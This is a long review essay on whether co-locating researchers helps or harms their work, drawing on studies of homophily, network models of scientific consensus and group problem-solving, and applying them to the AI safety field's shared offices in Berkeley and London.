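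Email, video and visits help more once a project is under way. How much contact a project needs depends on the work. Two established scientists who each have their own part of an experiment can probably manage with regular calls and a few visits a year. That is probably too little for a junior researcher who needs frequent feedback, since even software engineers on the same team gave each other less feedback when they sat in separate buildings.

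Long-distance collaborators may produce more novel work if they have worked together before. Fassio, Mattsson and colleagues (2026), in *When Global Pipelines Generate Novelty*, studied 17,522 papers that scientists at the drug company AstraZeneca wrote between 2000 and 2020. When the company's scientists collaborated with academics in other countries, the papers tended to be more novel if the partners had once belonged to the same institution. Fassio and colleagues found no such link for partners in the same country. They think old ties make up for distance by allowing the deep, exploratory exchanges that new ideas require. But the pattern could also arise if people keep up a foreign partnership with a former colleague only when the project is unusually interesting.

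Tacit knowledge is the hardest of the three to pass on at a distance. *ICT, Collaboration, and Science-Based Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2020), an earlier version of the BITNET study, reports that the extra patents after BITNET came from fields where knowledge is easy to write down. We would expect this if email conveys formulas and data well but skills badly. Video can show a technique, which BITNET could not, so the gap between skills and written knowledge may be smaller now.

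Conferences help spread some knowledge that nobody has written down yet. A French scientist told Chai and Freeman about learning of microRNAs, small molecules that help to control genes, in a train station on the way to a conference, well before anyone published on them. Such news takes minutes to pass on, but practical skills probably take weeks, so a three-month visit to a good lab is likely to be worth more for learning them than a dozen conferences.

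## Do people who share a space mix with those unlike them?

Most of the studies so far count how many people a researcher talks to, writes with or cites. Those contacts are more likely to bring new ideas if they know things the researcher doesn't, but people tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of research and finds homophily in marriages, friendships and working relationships, and even in who appears together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divide people's networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. People also associate with others who share their values and beliefs.

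### Choice and opportunity

People can end up with contacts like themselves because they prefer them or because they have few others to choose from. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in an office share a background, such as training in the same discipline. If everyone talked to colleagues at random, about 80% of the contacts of someone in the majority would share that background. If people were twice as likely to talk to any given colleague of their own background as to one of another, the figure would rise to 89%.

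If only half the people in the wider field have that background, the share of the office member's contacts who have it is 39 percentage points higher than random mixing across the field would produce. The makeup of the office accounts for 30 of those points and personal preference for nine.

Sociologists draw the line between opportunity and preference in different places. McPherson and colleagues define baseline homophily as the similarity that random mixing in a population would produce, and inbreeding homophily as anything above it. They warn that inbreeding homophily is not purely choice. If the population is the whole field, for example, all 39 points count as inbreeding homophily, although only nine come from preference. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, use a division that suits an office better. They define induced homophily as the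 similarity that random mixing within groups would produce, and choice homophily as the rest.

When an office admits people by referral or for a shared outlook, its admissions therefore determine much of how people mix there. In the example, removing everyone's preference for similar people would lower the share of similar contacts from 89% to 80%. Admitting equal numbers from each background would lower it to 66%, even if everyone kept the same preference.

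Many workplaces are at least as uniform as this. McPherson and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which the median American workplace was 80% white and 34% of workplaces employed only white people.

### Similar people join the same groups

Kossinets and Watts tried to separate choice from opportunity using a year of email among 30,396 students, faculty and staff at a large American university. They gave each pair a similarity score from 0 to 6, with one point for each characteristic the two people shared: gender, age, academic field, status (such as undergraduate or professor), years at the university, and whether they came from the United States. Each additional point nearly doubled the odds that a pair would start emailing each other. Pairs who matched on all six were almost 50 times as likely to start as pairs who matched on none.

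Similarity made almost no difference to whether people who already belonged to the same group formed a new tie. The university's records listed classes but not clubs or seminars, so Kossinets and Watts counted two people as sharing a group if both had received at least 140 of the same mass emails in a semester. Among these pairs, those who matched perfectly were only about 18% more likely to form a tie than those who didn't match at all, which was barely distinguishable from no effect.

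But similar people were much more likely to be in the same group in the first place. Among pairs who had not shared a group in the autumn, those who matched on all six characteristics were about 300 times as likely to share one in the spring as those who matched on none. Some of this difference is almost automatic, since a university puts people from the same department on the same mailing lists. The study also had no data on race or income, and people may be choosier about those.

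This study suggests that people in a group will form ties with whoever else is in it, which makes the choice of members important. It supports the point about admission rules only indirectly, because it did not involve admitting people to an office.

### Does sharing a floor weaken the preference?

For the classic study of friendship and proximity, Leon Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back looked at housing for married students at MIT in the 1940s. Residents most often chose their next-door neighbours as friends. Staircases and mailboxes also mattered, because they determined who passed whom. But the residents were much alike to begin with, so the study shows how proximity affected friendships among similar people, not whether it would have brought together people who had little in common.

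In theory, proximity could either strengthen or weaken people's tendency to mix with those like them. People who prefer similar company may use the extra opportunities to get to know similar neighbours. Or they may discover that someone their own age shares none of their interests, and so come to care less about similarity.

In *Close Encounters*, Reagans (2011) tested these predictions with 182 teachers at five American schools. Up to four times over a year and a half, the teachers reported how often they talked to each colleague. They talked more if their classrooms were on the same floor or their breaks overlapped. They also talked more with colleagues of a similar age, especially when that age was unusual for the school. Sharing a floor strengthened this preference for colleagues of a similar age.

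But Reagans concludes that teachers of different ages also formed stronger ties when they had more opportunity. Suppose a teacher talks ten times a week with colleagues like her and five times with colleagues unlike her. After she moves to their floor, those numbers rise to 20 and eight. She now has more conversations with people unlike her, but those conversations make up 29% of her total, down from 33%. A funder who wants people to hear unfamiliar ideas may care most about the number of such conversations, while one who worries about people forming a closed group may care more about the share.

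The evidence that proximity strengthened the preference for similar colleagues is limited. Reagans found no such effect from shared breaks, or on how emotionally close teachers felt to each other. The data on closeness came only from the first two surveys, and the effect on how often teachers talked was also not statistically significant in those two surveys alone. The schools also varied too little in gender and race to test those characteristics properly.

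The number of alternatives may also matter. In-Mind's *To affinity and beyond!* describes a study in which both American and Japanese participants said they would prefer a new friend similar to themselves. But the less freedom people felt they had to choose their relationships, the less their actual friends resembled them. McPherson and colleagues report something similar in school classrooms, where children from a small racial minority were more likely to become close to classmates of another race, probably because they had few classmates of their own race.

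If this holds for researchers, people could mix more in a small office than in a large hub with the same proportions of each group. A researcher with 300 colleagues can find ten who share her training and opinions and rarely needs to talk to the rest, while one with 15 has lunch with whoever is there.

### Eighty minutes at a party

Email and questionnaires reveal little about how people behave in a room where they can talk to anyone. For *Do people mix at mixers?*, Ingram and Morris (2007) invited executives studying for an MBA to an 80-minute networking party. Each guest wore an electronic tag that recorded when two people faced each other within about 2.4 metres, and the researchers counted contact of at least a minute as an encounter. They analysed 92 guests, who on average were already on friendly terms with about a third of the others.

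About 95% of the guests had said their main aim was to make new contacts. Yet at any given moment, a guest was more than three times as likely to start talking to someone they had strongly liked before the party as to someone they didn't know. The average guest had 14 encounters, about half of them with existing friends. Morris told Columbia Business School that relationships have to be maintained, so the time guests spent with friends was not necessarily wasted.

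On average, guests were no more likely to talk to people of their own sex, race, educational background or type of job than to others. But two men were almost twice as likely to talk if they were of the same race. Guests also favoured their own sex at first, by more than 50%, but this preference disappeared once the two people had had about 14 encounters between them. And guests were about a quarter more likely to join a conversation if the group already included a person of their own race.

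An organiser who wants people of different races to talk might therefore avoid leaving anyone as the only member of their race in a group. But about three-quarters of the guests were white, so the results on race depend heavily on how roughly 23 people behaved at one party.

Ingram and Morris argue that homophily in friendships probably comes more from the places that bring similar people together than from a strong preference for similar company. But their data are also consistent with such a preference, because the guests all attended the same programme and their friendships before the party were still homophilous on every characteristic studied. People may talk to almost anyone at a party but be choosier about whom they see again. If so, a count of first conversations in a new office will overstate how much its occupants will mix in the long run.

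### Can a weak preference grow?

About 60% of new ties in the university's email network formed between people who already had a contact in common, so each choice of contact affects whom a person is likely to meet next. Kossinets and Watts speculate that even a weak preference for similar people could grow through repeated choices into strong homophily, much as mild preferences about neighbours can lead to segregated cities. They did not simulate this.

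A simple calculation suggests that how much people mix depends on how strongly they prefer contacts like themselves. Suppose a large university is split evenly between two backgrounds. If 60% of a person's contacts share their background, so do 52% of their contacts' contacts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If people then choose new contacts from this second circle with the same preference, the share of similar contacts rises to 62% in the next round and eventually settles at about 63%. But if the preference is strong enough to make 75% of the first contacts similar, the share rises to 83%, then 89%, then 92%, and keeps climbing towards 100%.

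Real networks don't separate completely into groups of similar people. Kossinets and Watts point out that people always form a few ties with distant strangers, and that their jobs require them to deal with colleagues of all kinds.

Recruitment by referral could have a similar effect on an office. In the office of 100 where 80 people share a background, 89% of the majority's contacts are also in the majority, as are 68% of the minority's contacts. If all members refer people who resemble their contacts at work, about 85% of newcomers will belong to the majority. The office becomes more uniform even though both groups have the same preference and nobody intends to exclude anyone. Open applications would break this cycle if they reached people the members don't know.

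### Do similar coauthors write weaker papers?

The best-known evidence that working with similar people harms research concerns ethnicity. *Collaborating with People Like Me* (Freeman and Huang, 2015) examined more than 2.5 million papers by US-based scientists from 1985 to 2008. Scientists of similar ethnicity wrote papers together more often than expected from their numbers. Papers whose authors were more ethnically similar tended to appear in lower-impact journals and receive fewer citations.

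Author quality explains part of this. Scientists with weaker publication records were more likely to write with people of their own ethnicity, so their papers might have been cited less regardless of their coauthors. Freeman and Huang still found a gap after they accounted for past records. But a publication record is a rough measure of ability, and an even rougher one of whether a particular project was promising.

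The authors' networks may explain some of the remaining difference in citations. An Indian and a Brazilian chemist may have more colleagues between them who will notice their paper than two Indian chemists with many colleagues in common. The same may be true of a team spread over several universities. Mixed teams could therefore get more citations without having done better science.

Freeman and Huang also found that papers with authors in more places and with longer reference lists were cited more. They interpret all these results as a benefit of diversity. The results have conflicting implications for anyone planning a shared office, because mixed teams did better, but so did teams that were not all in one place.

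Ethnicity is also an indirect measure of what people know. Two physicists from different continents may have learned the same methods from the same textbooks, and may agree with each other more than two from the same town do. The study can't show whether a team would gain more from adding someone with a different nationality, discipline or opinion.

### What similarity is good for

Kossinets and Watts cite research suggesting that people find it easier to judge, understand and trust others with similar experience, which makes it less risky to start working with them. Two people trained in the same methods can also begin a project without first agreeing on what their terms mean. These advantages may explain why the 90-minute sessions at Harvard mainly benefited pairs from the same clinical area.

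These advantages come from different kinds of similarity. People need related training to share a vocabulary, and an office can select for that by admitting people who work on related problems. They don't need the same nationality, friends or opinions about which problems matter most.

Similarity may also help relationships last. McPherson and colleagues report that ties between dissimilar people break more often. In the university's email network, however, the difference was small. The daily odds that a tie would lapse were about 1.2 times as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. Among people who shared a group, similarity made no clear difference. Sharing a group may therefore give dissimilar colleagues some of the stability that similar colleagues have without it.

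Trust based on a shared outlook can be partly mistaken. McPherson and colleagues note that people tend to assume their friends agree with them, when they just don't discuss the subjects they disagree about. An office that admits people for their shared views may contain more disagreement than its members realise, but they will learn little from it unless they discuss it.

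## Does close contact make researchers think alike?

Colleagues may be alike because they chose to work with people like themselves, but they can also grow more alike by working together. Idea convergence is this growing similarity in the topics, methods and beliefs of researchers in close contact. Labs that became neighbours at Jussieu began to cite more of the same literature, which is a sign of convergence.

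Convergence does harm when researchers agree too early and stop doing the work that could have shown they were wrong. But researchers can also converge because the evidence is strong. Chemists, for example, agree about the atomic weight of carbon because they have measured it many times, and a funder would gain nothing by paying a few of them to question it.

### A model of researchers who share results

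In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated how this could happen, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between a method whose success rate everyone knows and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better. Those above 0.5 try the new method and the rest use the old one. Everyone then looks at their own results and those of their contacts, updates their belief and chooses again. The update follows Bayes' rule:

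new odds = old odds × P(results if the new method is better) / P(results if it is worse)

If everyone goes back to the old method, the mistake becomes permanent, because using the old method produces no evidence about the new one.

Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists try it, and both get mildly disappointing results, which are 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. When all four share these results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 0.46, so nobody tries the treatment again. If she had seen only her own results, her estimate would have been 0.56, and she would have carried on. Even if the treatment is better, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both optimists get such results.

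A simpler example shows how what is good for one group can differ from what is good for a field. Suppose the known method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%, but nobody knows this yet. Five research groups each try the new method ten times and drop it if it succeeds less than half the time. If they pool their 50 trials, the new method succeeds in fewer than half of them about 20% of the time, and all five groups drop it. If each group judges only its own ten trials, all five drop it about 0.1% of the time.

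An isolated group has only its own ten trials to go on, which are a poor guide. Each group has about a 26% chance of dropping the better method, and nearly four times out of five at least one group does. A group that wants to be right this year should therefore pool its results with the others. But the field is safer if the groups decide separately, because as long as one of them keeps using the better method, it will keep producing evidence that could persuade the others to return to it.

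They can only be won back if they eventually hear about that evidence. Zollman's researchers always had some contact with each other, in one of three arrangements. In the first, they formed a ring and each saw the results of two neighbours. In the second, one member of the ring was also in contact with everyone else. In the third, everyone saw everyone's results. The ring settled on the better method most often. The fully connected group did so least often, but it was much faster.

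Zollman then simulated every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with more of the possible links tended to be less reliable. Among six-person networks, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from about 200 rounds to more than 1,000. The difference in reliability arose because unlucky results reached more researchers in well-connected networks. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed method in a highly connected network as in a sparse one.

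### Thirty years without bacteria

Something similar seems to have happened in research on stomach ulcers. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors considered two explanations for ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that does not show the bacterium involved well. But the study was large and careful, so most researchers turned to acid, and they learned little about bacteria from studying it. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial explanation in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

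The ulcer case fits Zollman's model so well because no individual researcher had behaved unreasonably. But it is weak evidence against shared offices, because the researchers worked in many countries and had all read, or heard about, the same study. Journals spread results throughout a field, so researchers in different cities are far less isolated than the members of Zollman's ring. Proximity probably matters more for unpublished information, such as early results, reasons for abandoning a project, or a respected colleague's view that an idea is hopeless.

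### How often does less contact help?

Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks stayed the same whatever settings he chose. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a much wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage often disappeared. In the original simulations, the new method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points once the new method's success rate reached 51%, and there was no measurable difference at 52.5%.

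The ring's advantage also shrank as the number of researchers grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the connected group took an average of 20 rounds and the ring 1,977. If a round took a month, the connected group would need less than two years and the ring about 165, and the ring would avoid fewer than one failure in every hundred attempts.

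The same is true of the example with five groups. If each group runs 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results lead them to abandon the better method falls from 20% to about 1%. It also falls to about 1% with ten trials each if the new method works 65% of the time. In this model, limited contact helps only if evidence is scarce and the methods are hard to tell apart, so a field that gets clear answers quickly has little to gain from it.

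Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that sharing less data would be an odd response to a shortage of it. They suggest that researchers could share everything but demand more evidence before giving up on a method, or that some could keep exploring the less popular option. If the five groups pooled their results but dropped the new method only when it scored below 40%, they would abandon the better method about 1% of the time. But they would also be slow to abandon a bad one. If the new method really worked only 45% of the time, they would still be using it after the first 50 trials in about 80% of cases, compared with 28% under the original rule.

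In some related models, more contact makes a group more reliable. Rosenstock and colleagues describe one by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers regularly try the option they think is worse. Well-connected groups do better in this model because their members keep testing both options and wider contact lets everyone use the results. Well-connected groups also do better in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some researchers are biased and only want to win others over. In a later paper, *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), Zollman concluded that more contact can help people both to agree and to be right, but doesn't always.

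### Do people behave like the simulations?

Most later work on this question uses a different kind of problem, which can be pictured as a map where each point is a possible solution and its height is how well that solution works. Searchers can see only the ground near them, so they tend to climb the nearest hill and get stuck there, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. In a 2007 simulation of such a search, David Lazer and Allan Friedman found that a group whose members had only a few local contacts reached better solutions in the long run than a fully connected group. In the fully connected group, everyone soon moved to the best hill anyone had found and stopped looking for others.

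In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem. They linked the members of each group in one of eight network patterns, and the groups in which information travelled fastest did best.

Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic tried to reconcile the two results in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016). In their simulations, sparse networks did better when people copied the most successful person they could see. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks did better when people adopted the solution that most of their contacts were using. Following the majority probably slows people down enough to preserve some variety, since several of them have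 to adopt a new idea before it can spread.

Colleagues can also help each other without copying, as when one suggests a next step that the other had not seen. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) added this kind of help to the hill-climbing model. Each of its 16 simulated searchers had a skill that revealed some distant points on the map. A searcher who collaborated could use her contacts' skills to look further from where she stood, while one who copied moved to a contact's position.

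When the searchers only copied, they did better arranged in a line than all in contact, but full contact was better when they only collaborated. On hard problems, the best solution found by a fully connected group of copiers was worse than the best found by the same number of people working alone, although the group's average member did better. Copying in full contact is therefore a bad choice for a field that needs one person to find the answer, but it may be a good one for a group of doctors who each have to treat patients well.

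These simulations show that either result is possible, but not which one describes research. The experiment closest to real technical work is Brackbill and Centola (2020), *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, which ran 16 competitions where data scientists looked for solutions to statistical modelling problems. Groups consistently found better solutions when information travelled slowly than when it travelled fast. But participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, and a researcher choosing between two research agendas rarely has scores to compare.

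Contact may also have different effects on the facts people gather and the theories they form. In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Shore, Bernstein and Lazer put people in 16-person networks and asked them to solve a complex problem. Some networks were densely clustered, meaning that a person's contacts were also in contact with each other, as in most offices. People in these networks collected more varied information but came up with less varied theories. A research group could try to get variety in both by sharing data early and asking members to write down their own theories before comparing them.

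### Groups that meet now and then

In all these studies the links stayed fixed, but researchers can also work apart for a while and then meet. Derex and Boyd (2016) tested something like this in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, with 144 students in Montpellier in groups of six. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, each student tried to cure an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients. The most effective treatments required two separate intermediate discoveries.

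In some groups, all six students could see one another's solutions throughout the experiment. Other groups worked as three pairs that exchanged members twice, as the review *Collective minds* describes. According to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016), 58% of students in the paired groups found the most complex treatments, while nobody in the fully connected groups did. The pairs produced more varied solutions, and the exchanges let them combine what they had found.

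The difference is large, but there were only 24 groups, and Derex and Boyd had designed a problem that required following two different paths. A fully connected group that put all its effort into one path was bound to fail. If the problem had needed a single long series of improvements, the fully connected groups would probably have done better, because they shared each improvement at once.

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer tested the timing of contact more directly in a 2018 experiment. People in groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some saw each other's answers in every round, some only in occasional rounds and some never. Groups in constant contact had good average answers but found the shortest route less often than groups with no contact. People in intermittent contact learned from one another but kept searching on their own. Their groups found the shortest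 route about as often as groups with no contact, and their average answers were about as good as those of groups in constant contact.

The gap between meetings has to be long enough for people to learn something new. If the five groups in the earlier example meet right after their first ten trials and decide on the pooled results, they drop the better method 20% of the time, just as if they had been together from the start. If four of the groups instead keep using the new method and each run another 100 trials before all five meet, the chance that the pooled results still put its success rate below half is only about 1%.

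People can also meet too rarely to combine what they know. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on people and animals, describes the medicinal plants used by the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps. Together they used 32 plants, but no one knew all of them. The review suggests that separate camps let different knowledge develop and that occasional contact combines it. It also cites a model in which a moderate number of links worked best, because too many reduced the variety of solutions and too few left people unable to combine them.

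For researchers, these results favour conferences and visits over permanently sharing a building, at least while a field is still looking for its best approach. However, the results come from experiments lasting about an hour, with students and volunteers who already knew what problem they were trying to solve. None of them had to learn a skill from a colleague or find a collaborator, and longer contact may be worth some loss of variety when researchers need to do either.

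### Do close-knit communities get more wrong?

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the automated result went in the same direction, so about half the claims would pass by chance.

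The main analysis covers 2,493 claims with at least two published findings each. A community counted as centralised if a few scientists had written many of the papers about a claim. The odds that a claim replicated were 0.36 times as high in the most centralised communities as in the least (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). For example, if 75% of the claims from the least centralised communities replicated, about 52% of those from the most centralised would, which is hardly better than chance. The analysis also measured how independent the teams studying a claim were, based on whether their papers had authors in common. The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims with the most independent teams as for those with the least independent.

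Two papers on the same claim reported an effect in the same direction 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time if they did not. Claims studied by overlapping teams replicated less often, which suggests that the extra agreement did not come from better work. Danchev and colleagues also found that a widely supported claim from a highly centralised community had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim from a single paper.

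It's less clear that centralisation caused the errors. Suppose a lab publishes a false claim and five other labs try to confirm it, fail and publish nothing. The only papers on the claim will come from the original lab, so the community will look centralised because the claim was false. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that scientists often don't publish results that contradict earlier work, which makes this explanation plausible.

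The study also measured who wrote the papers, not where they worked, so ten independent groups in one building could count as decentralised, while scientists in three countries who always publish together would count as centralised. Separate groups that share a building but check each other's results with their own methods might therefore avoid much of the problem. That independence would be hard to keep if sharing a building leads the groups to write papers together, as its supporters hope. Danchev and colleagues describe a trade-off, since repeat collaborators tend to be more productive.

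### When agreement is justified

Agreement among researchers is good evidence if they reached it separately. Suppose five researchers start out undecided about an idea, and each finds separate evidence that is twice as likely if the idea is right. Their combined evidence puts the odds at 32 to 1 in its favour (2⁵), a probability of 97%. If all five instead heard about one colleague's evidence over lunch, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. The five may feel equally sure in either case, and an outsider counting how many experts agree can't tell the difference.

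People in constant contact easily lose track of where their opinions came from. When a colleague repeats an argument back to the person who first made it, it sounds like independent support. Research groups can reduce this problem, even in a shared office, by asking people for their estimates before a discussion and asking afterwards which evidence changed their minds. But these steps can't make old evidence independent, so important results still need to be checked by people who didn't help produce them.

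Early agreement is also much more dangerous when the work everyone has chosen produces little evidence about the option they rejected, because they are then less likely to find out if they were wrong. Ulcer researchers who all studied acid could work for decades without learning much about bacteria, whereas engineers who all adopt the same bridge design will learn about its faults if bridges start to crack.

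Continuing to pursue several approaches has drawbacks too. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Paul Smaldino and colleagues argue that many ways of improving group decisions work because they prolong a temporary variety of solutions. The variety has to be temporary because researchers who never agree can't build on the answer when someone finds it. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the same mechanisms do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works. If a new drug clearly saves lives, more patients die while some doctors refuse to prescribe it.

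A field can avoid abandoning a better method too early without splitting its effort evenly. If the five groups get disappointing results from the new method, four could return to the old one while the fifth keeps testing. If the new method's success rate is five percentage points lower, the fifth group gets about one fewer success in every 20 trials. But if the rate is five points higher and everyone has dropped the method, all five groups each miss about one success in every 20 trials until somebody tries it again.

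## How well do these findings carry over to AI safety researchers?

AI safety researchers disagree about which methods will work, and few experiments can settle the question quickly. Close contact is most likely to make a field agree too early under these conditions. But many AI safety researchers are beginners, and in other fields beginners gain most from working near experienced colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how sharing a building affects AI safety research, so a funder has to judge how far findings about chemists, engineers and inventors apply to it.

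### How many people, and where?

About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from an estimated 400 in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The analysis puts yearly growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. At those rates, the total would reach nearly 1,400 in 2026.

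These figures are rough because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another inferred from past revisions that the true number of technical researchers could be 50% to 100% higher.

The 67 active technical organisations in the analysis have an average of nine people each. An organisation that small gives a new researcher few colleagues, which is one reason to share an office with other organisations.

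The AI companies employ much of the field. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson counted about 373 of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. There is no sharp line between safety work and ordinary engineering at these companies, so another person's count could be very different. The largest technical team in government is at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has over 100 technical staff, according to its job advertisement *Chief Research Officer*.

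The San Francisco Bay Area and London appear to be the main centres, though none of these counts is broken down by city. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues call London the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies have offices.

The best-known shared offices are in the same two places. Constellation, in Berkeley, has more than 300 visitors a week, according to its *Astra Fellowship* page, although a 2025 job advertisement, *Visiting Fellow*, mentions only "over 100 researchers and staff". FAR.Labs, also in Berkeley, houses more than 40 people, according to the job advertisement *Co-working Space Manager*. In London, LISA houses several organisations and training programmes, and researchers from more than 50 other organisations and universities.

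If all the weekly visitors were different people who worked full time on AI safety, the two Berkeley offices would reach about a quarter of the field each week. The real share is probably lower, since some visitors must be officials, students or people who use both offices.

### What the offices are for

Constellation lists four aims: placing people in important jobs, helping founders start organisations, helping existing organisations grow, and getting people across the field to work together. Only the last depends directly on proximity. In *Operations Generalist*, an advertisement for office staff, Constellation says it differs from a conference because it operates continuously. FAR.AI, the research organisation that runs FAR.Labs, similarly says in *Programs* that it hopes to speed up progress by bringing varied people and ideas together in one place.

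Fox and colleagues, who founded LISA, make the most detailed case. They argue that people who finish a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, often can't find a job in the field, and that those who carry on alone have nobody to challenge their ideas. In a shared office, such a researcher could get ten minutes of criticism of an idea in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, or help setting up software. Software engineers gave each other this kind of help less often once they were a ten-minute walk apart.

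LISA also offers help with visas, housing and administration, and planned to handle grants and payroll for its members. Researchers could receive most of this help anywhere. If it accounts for much of what they value about LISA, a funder could provide it to researchers in many cities without leasing offices.

### What the offices have measured

Constellation reports that more than 80% of the first group on its Astra Fellowship, a five-month programme in Berkeley, now work full time in AI safety. But Constellation selects people who already want such a career and are capable of one. If 60 of every 100 fellows would have found these jobs anyway, the programme added only about 20 researchers per hundred. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate of the programme's effect.

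Even that comparison could overstate the benefit to the field. If employers have a fixed number of jobs, a fellow who gets one displaces another applicant. Fox and colleagues describe a shortage of jobs. Astra probably adds more researchers when its fellows start organisations, as some have done, than when they fill existing posts.

LISA's evidence consists of statements from its tenants, collected in its *Testimonials Member Organisations*. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, credits the office with several research collaborations. Leap Labs met its first full-time research hire there. At least two MATS participants began projects with LISA members they had not worked with closely before.

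Satisfied tenants are a biased sample, and none of them can know whom they would have met elsewhere. But their accounts are more specific than most stories about Building 20, because several describe people who met in the office and then worked together. The clearest cases involve newcomers, who would otherwise have had to write to strangers to find these collaborators.

### Who works with whom?

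Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. They distinguish safety research, which covers highly capable systems, deception and existential risk, from ethics research, which covers present harms and social bias. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Safety and ethics authors were also further apart in the network of coauthors, so a researcher would need more introductions to reach someone in the other community.

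Some collaboration within each community would happen by chance. If the communities were equal in size, random pairing would keep 50% of collaborations within them. If one had 80% of the authors, it would keep 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The observed figure is higher than either, but specialisation could explain much of the difference. A researcher who tests models for deception has little reason to write a paper with one who audits hiring software, even if they sit next to each other.

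How much the gap between the AI safety and AI ethics communities matters depends partly on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that it includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how people in the field talk about their work. If the broad definition is right, an office that admits only one of the two communities leaves out part of its own field. On a narrower definition, ethics is a neighbouring field, and the case for sharing an office depends on whether the two fields have problems in common.

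Many people who write safety papers also seem to have no link to the organisations that fill the shared offices. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers accepted at the three largest machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The share about safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3% over that period. The team searched the text of 954 safety papers from 2026 for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in 150 (16%). Among safety papers from 2019, it found them in five out of nine.

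The team estimates that it missed about 10% of links to organisations, which would barely change the result. A bigger problem is that conference papers represent the safety organisations' work poorly, since much of it appears as preprints, reports and blog posts. AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they try to, is a core topic of the Astra Fellowship but accounts for only nine of the 2,328 safety papers in the data. The 16% figure therefore understates how much these organisations contribute. Still, it suggests that hundreds of people outside their network write about safety.

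### A shared culture

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the culture of researchers who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They trace this culture to the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. They say the community develops and spreads its ideas through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on their account and says this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

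None of the four means requires people to share a building. Researchers in London and Berkeley who read the same forum and the same forecasts may come to think alike without meeting. Spreading researchers across cities would therefore probably do less to keep the field from agreeing too early than the simulations of separate groups suggest.

Funding could have the same effect. In the conference data, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, while only ten credit the next most common philanthropic funder. Researchers who hope for a grant from the same funder have a reason to choose topics it favors, wherever they work.

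Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and that they may have lost some of academia's strengths in escaping its drawbacks. Fox and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism, promising to guard against groupthink at LISA and to support many research agendas so that if some fail, the others need not.

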